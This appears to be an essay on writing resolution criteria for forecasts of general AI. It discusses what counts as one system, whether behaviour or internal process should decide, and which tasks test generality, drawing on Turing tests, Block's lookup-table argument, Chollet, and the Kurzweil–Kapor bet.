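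Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem for superintelligence. They note that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances, and they require it to exceed what large groups of human experts can do, so it qualifies whether it is an individual or a group. However, they use AGI to mean a system roughly as intelligent as a single person, at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A team of models could reach that level even if each model would fall short alone. The same problem arises in most forecasting questions about general AI, because they use tasks that a single person can do.

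### The case for testing the whole system

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make the most direct argument for a wide boundary. They recommend evaluating a system as a whole, including any tools or modules built into it. Isolating the core model will become impractical, they argue, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the bare model would also be a worse guide to what people will get when they use the product. And the human brain has modules with different functions too, so having parts can't by itself disqualify a machine.

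Burnell and colleagues admit that when a model is tested with a harness, part of the score is due to the harness. Counting that part is a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search instead. Burnell and colleagues have no general solution beyond handling each test separately and giving the human participants the same tools.

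This objection is serious for a psychologist who wants to know whether a machine has a good memory. It is much less serious for a forecaster who wants to know when machines could replace most office workers, because an employer doesn't care whether an answer came from memory or a search.

Some researchers go further and expect the combination itself to make AI general. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) summarizes it as a large collection of services that use each other's outputs. One service might model the world, another might make plans, and a third might make decisions. Each has limited resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent. Some of the services develop and train new ones, so the collection can extend itself to tasks that nobody had listed, which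 a router over a fixed set of specialists cannot do.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, build on this with the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, one agent has to produce a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends. The first then combines the results.

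Tomašev and colleagues expect this mostly for economic reasons. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialist models and the software to direct them. Standard protocols already let agents from different developers find each other and exchange work. The network might not need a central coordinator. It might also include people hired for narrow jobs, in which case it would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. They describe AGI in this scenario as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

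It is hard to write a forecasting question about a patchwork AGI. *Distributional AGI Safety* concedes that such a system may have no clear moment of arrival and that people may not recognize it immediately. The paper proposes looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range to count as general. To check this, somebody would have to test the members separately as well as the network, and the members may belong to dozens of companies and change every week. The paper also suggests tracking the complexity of the tasks that the best teams can do. A question writer can use that trend by picking a threshold, but the date then depends heavily on the threshold.

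Two position papers from 2026 argue that general AI will need more than a single model. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that a language model holds many patterns but needs a separate layer to select among them, check the reasoning, keep track of commitments and decide when to stop. In Chang's design, several agents debate under supervision. If Chang is right, a question that counts only a single model as the system would exclude the component that makes AI general, and might never resolve as yes.

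Liao and colleagues argue mathematically that a routed team of specialists could learn from far fewer examples than a single model. The number of examples needed to learn a problem can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions (roughly, the independent features that matter), and a single model must handle all the dimensions at once, while each specialist handles only a few. The argument assumes that tasks divide cleanly into distinct kinds, which is true of a short list of tasks but much less obviously of tasks in the world. It also assumes that the single model starts with no knowledge of that structure, although a large network can presumably learn some of it. By their own account, a router makes more mistakes as it chooses among more specialists, which also limits the advantage. They acknowledge that teams of agents often fail in practice, and attribute this to poor design.

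### The case for insisting on one model

Counting only a single model as one system preserves an inference that many people want to draw from the word "general". A single network that does a thousand different tasks will quite likely do the next one too, because it had to learn things that the tasks share, whereas a collection of a thousand specialists may need another specialist. The single-network result is therefore more useful to someone who wants to know whether AI could soon take on jobs that nobody has tested.

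The narrower boundary also ties the forecast to progress in AI. Under wider boundaries, the resolution date depends partly on how much work engineers put into routers, tools and instructions for the tasks in the question. For example, the harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but a harness that suits one benchmark doesn't make the model more intelligent. A new model also has a release date that someone can look up, unlike a patchwork of services.

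It is uncertain how much later a question would resolve if it required a single model, but the difference may be smaller than one would expect from the arguments about architecture. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations. None beat a random choice between two good models at the same average cost, and some did more than 10 percentage points worse. The researchers also compared 26 models and found that they specialize too weakly for a router to gain much. Combining models adds little breadth when the best ones are all generalists. But the tests covered only single requests, not robots or projects that last for weeks, where combining models may help much more.

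Even a small difference can decide a question with a sharp threshold. In Lee's experiment, the best single model answered 83% of the questions and the fixed table answered 89%. If a forecasting question had required 85%, it would have resolved no under the first boundary and yes under the fourth, on the same day and with the same models.

However, a strict boundary would make the verdict on a closed product depend on what the developer says about it, and a company that has just sold a router as "one unified system" may not use those words as they are used in the question. A strict boundary could also leave a question open for years after composite systems had taken over most of the work that people wanted to know about.

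The product boundary is the better default for most questions about what AI will be able to do, because it gives the resolver something definite to test. Its main drawback is that results on the tested tasks no longer support conclusions about untested ones, but including tasks that the developer could not prepare for can restore at least some of that support. The one-model boundary makes sense when the person asking wants to know about a single network. In that case the criteria should say "one set of trained weights", because "unified" is already used to describe products that have several.

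## Should outward behaviour decide the question?

The resolver can use a system boundary to decide what to test, but not to decide whether passing the test is enough. Two products could give identical answers to every test question, one by working them out and the other by copying them from a stored list. Many people who ask about general AI would want to count only the first.

### The case for behaviour

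In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) faced much the same problem as someone writing a forecasting question. He began with "Can machines think?" and considered defining the words by their ordinary use. He thought this absurd because an opinion poll would then settle the answer. So he replaced the question with a closely related one in clearer words.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. If interrogators misidentified the man in, say, 30% of games, the machine would have to fool them about as often. The result doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, and everyone could agree on it even if some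 doubted that the machine thinks.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and drew up six principles for a good one, starting with a focus on "capabilities, not processes". On this view, general AI need not think the way people do or be conscious. A machine's capabilities are easier to measure than whether it thinks, and they matter more for its effects on the world. Scientists also have no agreed way to detect consciousness, so a definition that required it would be impractical.

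In a footnote to this principle, Morris and colleagues expect that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, may one day make it possible to measure processes, and that future definitions may use such measures. Their objection to process criteria is therefore partly practical and could weaken. But better tools would not make a system's internal processes more relevant to someone who only wants to know how it will affect the job market.

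Even the classification by Morris and colleagues depends on one fact about how a system works inside. It has a category called "General Non-AI", which includes Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that passes small tasks to human workers. Judged only by its output, Mechanical Turk would do well on a wide range of tasks. Every question about general AI therefore needs at least one condition on how the answers are produced, which is that no person may supply them. A resolver can enforce this fairly easily, for example by requiring answers faster than anybody could type them.

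In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use the behavioural argument to conclude that general AI has already arrived. They argue that we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates.

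Chen and three colleagues at the University of California sort that evidence into tiers, according to Johnson's article for the university. The "Turing-test" tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, but Chen and colleagues don't consider it necessary for general intelligence because few people make such discoveries. They conclude that large language models have reached the expert tier. They also argue that a system doesn't need a human-like design, since people would credit an alien with intelligence even if they knew it only by radio.

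The method of Chen and colleagues doesn't provide a resolution criterion. They accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but a forecasting question needs one.

Judging a system by its behaviour is also more practical, whatever one thinks about minds. Companies often keep their designs secret, and even full access might not be enough to check a criterion about design. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. A resolver with a model's complete weights would still have no accepted way to confirm that the model "really reasons".

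Designs also change before long-running forecasting questions close. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a period when AI researchers widely believed they could solve intelligence by writing human skills as formal rules and human knowledge as explicit databases. Until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often didn't mention learning. A question about general AI written in 1975 that required a database of rules would exclude today's language models, while one about holding a typed conversation would still be usable.

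### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that could pass a conversation test of any fixed length without being intelligent. He first put the behavioural view in its best form by removing human judges, who are easy to fool, and defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible".

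A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers writing out every conversation in which one side's replies make sense, and a machine that stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator answers, it looks for conversations that start with those three lines, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

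Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. But his argument rules out only some ways of producing it and doesn't require any particular one. He also imagined Martians who act like us but whose minds work very differently, and said it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. A question writer who accepts this has a reason to ban stored answers, but not to require a single network or a brain-like design.

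The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses an old estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them mean something. With about 100 sentences in an hour, the number of conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer in philosophy. A forecaster, however, can safely ignore the possibility that a company will build this machine by 2035.

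Smaller tables are a more realistic worry. Block suggests combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Such a machine could be far from perfect and still do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. The nearest equivalent today is a model that has memorized a published test, since a table of 1,000 answers is enough to pass a fixed test of 1,000 questions.

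A table of stored replies soon fails on unforeseen questions. On Block's figures, a table of a trillion (10¹²) replies covers one in 1,000 of the meaningful single-sentence questions. If the tester adds a follow-up sentence, there are 10³⁰ possible pairs, and the same table covers one in 10¹⁸. A table of popular questions would do better than these fractions suggest, because real testers don't choose sentences at random. But stored replies are unlikely to fool a tester who asks about something unusual and follows up on the answer.

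Block considered the related objection that a machine with a list recorded last year could not discuss this year's news. He replied that an intelligent being may not know the news either, like Robinson Crusoe on his island. That is true, but if a tester handed over this morning's newspaper and asked about a story in it, Crusoe could read the story and answer, unlike the machine.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's diagnosis, arguing that the machine is unintelligent because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a careful enough account of behaviour could exclude the machine without referring to how it works inside. Question writers don't need to settle this dispute, because keeping the test questions unseen is a good precaution on either view.

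Block gives another example of a system that could pass a test made of unseen questions. A computer simulates every particle in your body, calculates what your fingers would type, and types it. It stores no answers, and it could continue for a decade by repeatedly solving the same equations. Block thought it would arguably not be intelligent, because it would only be mimicking your thinking by computing trajectories. No behavioural test could settle whether he is right. But an employer who wanted someone with your skills could use the simulation just as well, so people can make forecasts about jobs without deciding whether it is intelligent.

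In the discussion below the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the look-up table to argue against Chen and colleagues. He argued that when we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we rely partly on knowing that the person is human and isn't reading the answers from a phone. He compared this to judging fruit in a grocery store, where a quick look is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have spent a long time making convincing fakes.

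A small calculation shows how much such background knowledge matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of generally capable candidates pass an exam and only 5% of narrow ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a candidate is generally capable by

0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19

so someone who started at 50% should move to 95%. Now suppose the candidates are machines whose developers may have trained them on the exam, and 80% of the narrow ones pass. The factor falls to about 1.2, and the same person should move only to 54%.

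Maudlin is right that where an answer comes from affects what it proves. But a tester can recover most of the lost evidence by writing new questions, without examining the system's internals. Maudlin would not consider this sufficient, since he holds that output alone could not establish intelligence. It may still be enough to resolve a forecasting question about what AI can do.

### Skill and the speed of learning

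Chollet objects that with unlimited training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, a program can reach any level of skill at a given task and still be useless at the next one. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same of a chess program, because the intelligence may have been in the researchers who wrote it. Chollet concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills.

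Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two programs reach the same level at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. A test at the end would give them the same score, but Chollet would call the one that needed 50 games more intelligent, provided both started with the same relevant knowledge.

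*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this as moving the focus from outcomes to processes. This departs only partly from behavioural testing, because a tester can watch a system learn. A resolver can present a new game and count the attempts without looking inside the system, and Chollet's own ARC benchmark tests for new abilities in a similar way. But the resolver can't see how much related material the developer used in training. The old limit of ten SAT exams in question 3479 had that problem. Someone who agrees with Chollet can still write a question that outsiders can resolve, as long as it measures only the learning that happens during the test.

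Chen and colleagues, quoted in the Daily Nous discussion, reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but if both had to learn another game by next month, most people would bet on the faster learner.

The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected in the same discussion that an infant learns a language from a tiny fraction of the data a language model needs. This is true of the model's original training, but a model trained on an enormous amount of text might afterwards learn a new task from a few examples. The number of examples the finished system needs now is more useful for forecasting what it can take on next than the amount of data it needed for training.

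Learning speed probably shouldn't be the whole criterion either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats it as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, while those based on learning efficiency may be so tied to one kind of abstract puzzle that they measure a talent for such puzzles.

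### The same answers by different routes

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, so a correct output doesn't show that the system has the abilities a person would use to produce it. It cites a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. They could do this with new pictures, but nobody would conclude that they could reason flexibly about other subjects.

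Their more recent example compares people and language models as judges of news sources. The two often agreed on the final rating. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm judgment. The models tended to give confident ratings even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain.

This is a good argument against recording only the final rating, but it is a weaker argument against behavioural tests in general, because the researchers found the difference in behaviour. The Brier score would catch it too. Suppose a person and a model are each right about 70% of sources. If the person always reports 70% confidence, the average score is 0.21. If the model always reports 95%, its average is

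0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27

which is worse, although their ratings are equally accurate. Likewise, a tester who gave the pigeons some other task would soon find their limits.

A test can only sample a system's behaviour, and this part of the argument still stands. Two systems that agree on every tested task may work differently and give different answers on other tasks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention medical studies in which models kept giving accurate answers with key inputs missing, but became unstable when the conditions changed slightly. A model that can diagnose a patient without the information a diagnosis requires is probably relying on something else, which may be missing at another hospital.

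In another letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but we know how language models work, because people built them to predict the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, that mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to intelligence, so establishing general AI would require behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain.

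This would be unworkable as a resolution criterion. Everything a computer does has a cause in its mechanism, so a machine that researchers understood completely could never qualify, whatever it did. Vannacci's description of the mechanism is also very general. Training to predict text produced both GPT-3 and much more capable later models, so the description alone can't explain why one of them solves a problem that the other fails.

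Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make claims about what AI can't do, which are separate from their argument about processes. They write that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long-horizon reasoning and depend heavily on people to set up and correct their work.

Some of this already looks out of date. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI moved a 500,000-line codebase to another language in under two weeks, which doesn't fit well with a general weakness at long tasks.

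That project shows why claims about ability are easier to forecast than claims about process. People can usually tell when a machine has done what someone said it couldn't do. If a critic says the machine's process isn't real intelligence, people can't tell when that has been disproved unless the critic specifies what to look for. The project doesn't refute the argument about processes, though, because a machine might translate the code in a way no programmer would recognize as thinking.

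### Capability contortions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests behaviour but doesn't give credit for every way of producing it. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human ability tests. Ten broad abilities count for 10% each, and a system needs 100% to be AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

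GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 0% for long-term memory storage. The sample questions for that ability test recall of things like the name of someone the system met yesterday, an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, and the ending of a novel draft from the day before. A product could answer all of these by keeping the earlier conversations in its context window, the text a model can consider at one time, or by saving notes and searching them.

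Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They don't count a long context window as long-term memory, partly because long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They say that web search can similarly hide a model's inability to recall facts reliably. They also warn that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

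However, the restriction could exclude systems that work well by other means. For example, an AI accountant might keep excellent notes on every client and read them before each conversation. Many human accountants also rely on files, and after ten years the clients would have no reason to care whether the AI remembers them in its weights or in a file.

The line between an ability and a workaround is also hard to draw consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which let its router send questions to the reasoning model. That model works through a problem in text before answering, so it arguably uses its strength in language to make up for weaker reasoning, but they don't list this as a contortion.

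A resolver would have particular trouble with memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. Suppose one closed product has such a module and another searches a file, and both correctly answer that yesterday's visitor was Maria. The resolver can't score them differently without knowing how each one remembered the name. Full marks for memory would have raised GPT-5's total from 57% to 67%. More importantly, a question that required 100% might never resolve as yes if the leading systems kept using files.

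Grading is also difficult because the framework describes tasks without supplying a fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to estimate the score themselves. That is reasonable for research but awkward for a forecasting question, which needs a single verdict.

A question writer can use their diagnosis without restricting how the system is built. If saved notes fail over long periods, a project that lasts several weeks should expose the failure, because the system would have to apply corrections from the first week to new work in the third, by any method. If it succeeds using notes, the notes were good enough for that project. The resolver can record a failure without deciding what counts as memory.

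### Matching the criterion to the forecast

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article by Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and suggests that AI may have it in one sense but not in another. A resolver has to give a single answer, so the question writer must choose one sense, ideally based on what the forecast is for.

| Purpose of the forecast | What should decide | How knowledge of the inside can help |
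|---|---|---|
| To plan for AI taking over jobs | Performance on the work | It suggests where to look for failures |
| To prepare for a dangerous ability | Success at the dangerous task under controlled conditions | It may reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss |
| To predict a scientific advance | Evidence of the mechanism in question | It is what the forecast is about |
| To predict failures in new settings | The system's record in those settings | It gives forecasters evidence before there is a record |

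Chollet supports the first row. He calls task performance a perfectly appropriate measure when handling the task as specified is the whole goal, but deficient when people need a system that can adapt to situations its creators did not plan for, or that they can repurpose. Most jobs include some of those situations, so a forecast about employment should still include unfamiliar work, but it doesn't need to specify how the system does that work.

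Forecasting questions about risk may work better if they ask about specific dangerous abilities rather than "general AI". Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or conduct AI research without people, and note that some of these abilities could arrive before AGI. A government worried about its power grid should ask about attacks on power grids, because an AI that could carry one out would be dangerous even if it had no long-term memory and had learned inefficiently.

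A scientific forecast can reasonably require a particular mechanism. For example, someone might want to know when researchers will build a single network that keeps learning by changing its own weights. A product that saves notes would not count, however useful it was. The criteria should name the mechanism and require evidence that outsiders can examine, such as open weights and an independent replication. These criteria will miss an advance that a company keeps secret, but that is better than asking a resolver to guess the mechanism from the system's answers.

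Forecasts of failure are easy to misclassify because failure is a kind of behaviour, but the best way to predict it may be to know how the system works. A question about whether a system will break down in an unfamiliar hospital can resolve on the system's error rate there, while forecasters use whatever they know about its design to estimate that rate.

The same distinction helps with the rest of the table. A question can't resolve without a fact about how the system is built if that fact is one of its criteria. If the fact only helps testers find failures, a developer who withholds it makes their work harder, but the question can still resolve. Testers who learn that a product searches the web can switch to questions whose answers aren't online. If they learn that separate models handle pictures and speech, they can set tasks that need both at once. In both cases, the system's behaviour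 on those tests determines whether it passes.

Inspecting how a system works is unlikely to replace behavioural tests soon. Chollet lists inspection among the established ways to evaluate AI, but says that it mainly suits algorithms for fully described problems, such as the game Connect Four, where someone can prove that the program plays well. It is less suited to a general system because nobody can list every situation that the system might meet.

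Questions about ability could therefore include a sentence such as "Evidence about how the system works may justify further tests, but it cannot decide the result unless it shows that a person or a stored answer key supplied the answers."

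## Choosing tasks that test for generality

If a question resolves on a system's behaviour, the meaning of the answer depends largely on which tasks are chosen. Engineers can build a specialist system for each task on a short public list and connect the specialists with a router. Other kinds of task make this harder. In the table, a "bundle" is a system made only of specialists.

| Kind of task | What success shows | How it can mislead | Would a bundle fail? |
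|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public benchmarks | The system can do those tasks | Developers prepare for them, and scores soon reach the top of the scale | No, if it has a specialist for each |
| Held-out tasks | The system can do unseen tasks of that kind | The items are new, but the kind of task may be familiar | Only on tasks outside its specialists' fields |
| Tasks chosen live by hostile judges | The system withstands those judges | Judges may ask easy or irrelevant things | Yes, if the judges look for gaps |
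| Tasks that cross domains | The system can combine abilities | Developers can build a pipeline for a known combination | Usually, unless something coordinates the parts well |
| Learning something new during the test | The system can pick up a skill | Developers can train it on similar material | Yes, unless a part can learn or build new specialists |

### Fixed benchmarks age quickly

Question writers often use fixed benchmarks because they make forecasting questions easy to resolve. The tasks and the scoring exist before the question opens, and the resolver often only has to look up a number. But scores can rise much faster than the question writer expects.

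*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for a model that could use tools, which probably accounts for some of the rise. Still, a forecasting question written in early 2025 that treated a score of 50% as a sign of general AI would have resolved in less than two years.

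FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, became outdated even faster. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, had forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. He reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% by September.

AI didn't become general when it passed one of these thresholds. Question writers can fairly easily see which scores today's systems can't reach, but it is much harder to guess what a system that reaches them will still be unable to do. Setting the threshold at 99% doesn't solve this, and some of the remaining failures at that level may be mistakes in the answer key.

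A question that will stay open for a decade can specify a procedure for producing the tasks instead of listing them. The criteria can set who writes the tasks, what range of subjects the tasks cover and which people the system has to match, with the tasks written only shortly before the test.

### Held-out tasks and DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues designed a protocol at Google DeepMind that uses held-out tasks, which stay secret until the test. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

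The testers run the system on many tasks for each faculty, varying the format and difficulty, and an independent party audits the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. For each faculty, the testers calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms, which gives a profile of ten numbers.

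A forecasting question would also need a pass mark, which the protocol doesn't set. One option is to require a score above the human median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system meeting this standard would do well in many real-world settings. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would pass. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share would be larger, but most people would still fail. A question about matching a typical person could set a lower bar, such as the 25th percentile in every faculty.

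Nobody could run all of the protocol when Burnell and colleagues published it in March 2026. They found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and announced a contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, to design tests for five abilities.

Secrecy alone doesn't make a test general. If the hidden tasks are new exam questions in ten known subjects, a bundle of ten good specialists will pass. The tasks have to come from a wider range than the developer can cover. Suppose a bundle covers 90% of the fields that a tester might choose, and the tester picks fields at random. The chance that every pick falls within its coverage is

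0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% for ten picks, and 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% for 30.

### What short Turing tests measure

In a Turing test, a judge who chooses each question after reading the last answer can ask more questions wherever a system seems weak. This should make the test a good way to find gaps in the abilities of a bundle of narrow systems, but only if the judges look for them.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a three-party version of the test. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, in a split-screen chat lasting up to five minutes, and then had to pick the human. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

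The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), describes the experiment in more detail and adds a replication. The first two studies had 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Some models got only a minimal prompt that gave the aim of the game, some facts about its setup and recent news. Others also got a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

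The replication used 205 online workers and 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since retired. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the AI to be the human.

| System | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | – |
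| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, the 1960s imitation psychiatrist | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

This is strong evidence that AI can pass for a person in a short chat, but little evidence that it is general. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. A bundle with one good conversation program might have done well, because most interrogators never asked for anything else.

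The Turing test also penalizes some abilities. Interrogators were more accurate than usual when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, so a model has to hide some of its knowledge. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge without the persona prompt, but won half as often. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

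Stricter designs can help the judges, at least against weak models. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two settings. In the simple setting, people chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always the AI. In the stricter setting, they passed a quiz on the instructions and then compared the AI with a person for five minutes, and both the judge and the human witness earned a bonus if the judge was right. When the model was prompted to act human, correct verdicts rose from 44% (18 of 41) in the simple setting to 71% (22 of 31) in the stricter one. The samples are small, and several conditions changed at once, so it is unclear which one helped. Rahimov and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97%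 of the time.

In another variant, every participant is a judge. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, 2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into anonymous chat rooms of four. After three minutes, each participant, human or AI, had to name the humans in the room. Some models still passed as people. Because four participants shared the three minutes, there was even less time to test anyone's abilities.

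### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a much longer Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. In each trial, three judges interview four candidates by text: one computer and three people. Every interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial, and a session has at least three trials. A committee chooses the judges and the human candidates. Its members are Kurzweil, Kapor (or people they designate) and someone they both accept. The computer has to meet two conditions:

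- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitation could fail the ranking condition. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people, it would finish among the top two of the four about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour. The rules also don't specify whether the computer must pass one trial or all of them. On the ranking condition alone, a perfect imitation would have roughly an 88% chance of passing at least one of three trials and a 13% chance of passing all three. The committee could settle this in its detailed procedures, but forecasters have to guess until it does.

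A related Metaculus question also requires a test of at least two hours, with judges who are experts on how current AI fails. But an AI passes if half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, it has to outrank only one. A perfect imitation would finish last of six only one time in six, so this condition is much easier to meet than Kurzweil's ranking condition, even though the judges are better.

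Kurzweil's bet appears to be still open, and its rules provide for a final session in 2029. In one undated snapshot of *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), forecasters gave him an 85% chance of winning. The same page showed a median date of May 10, 2029 for the question with expert judges.

Traders commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?*, which asks about a "high quality" Turing test, discussed GPT-4.5's 73% result. One took it as strong evidence that AI would soon pass a full test, but pointed out that the criteria require a test of two hours or more. Another argued that no company will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the bet requires, so Kapor should win under the rules as written.

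Companies may never want a model that passes for human, but GPT-4.5 needed only a prompt to play a person, so special training may not be necessary. In two hours, a judge can teach the candidate a card game, return to a remark from the first ten minutes and ask for a proof. A bundle of narrow systems would probably fail that interview. But the trader's argument does show why the bet is a poor measure of general AI, since a system with every ability the judge looked for could also fail by answering too well for a human.

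### Hostile judges without the disguise

A question can keep the hostile judges but let the system admit that it is a machine. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an August 2026 news item from the Cambridge AI centre CHIA, describes an article in Science that argues against measuring AI progress by how well systems imitate people. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has proposed testing systems on work instead.

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) describes a test in which the subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, uses a computer with internet access and programs such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call center operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

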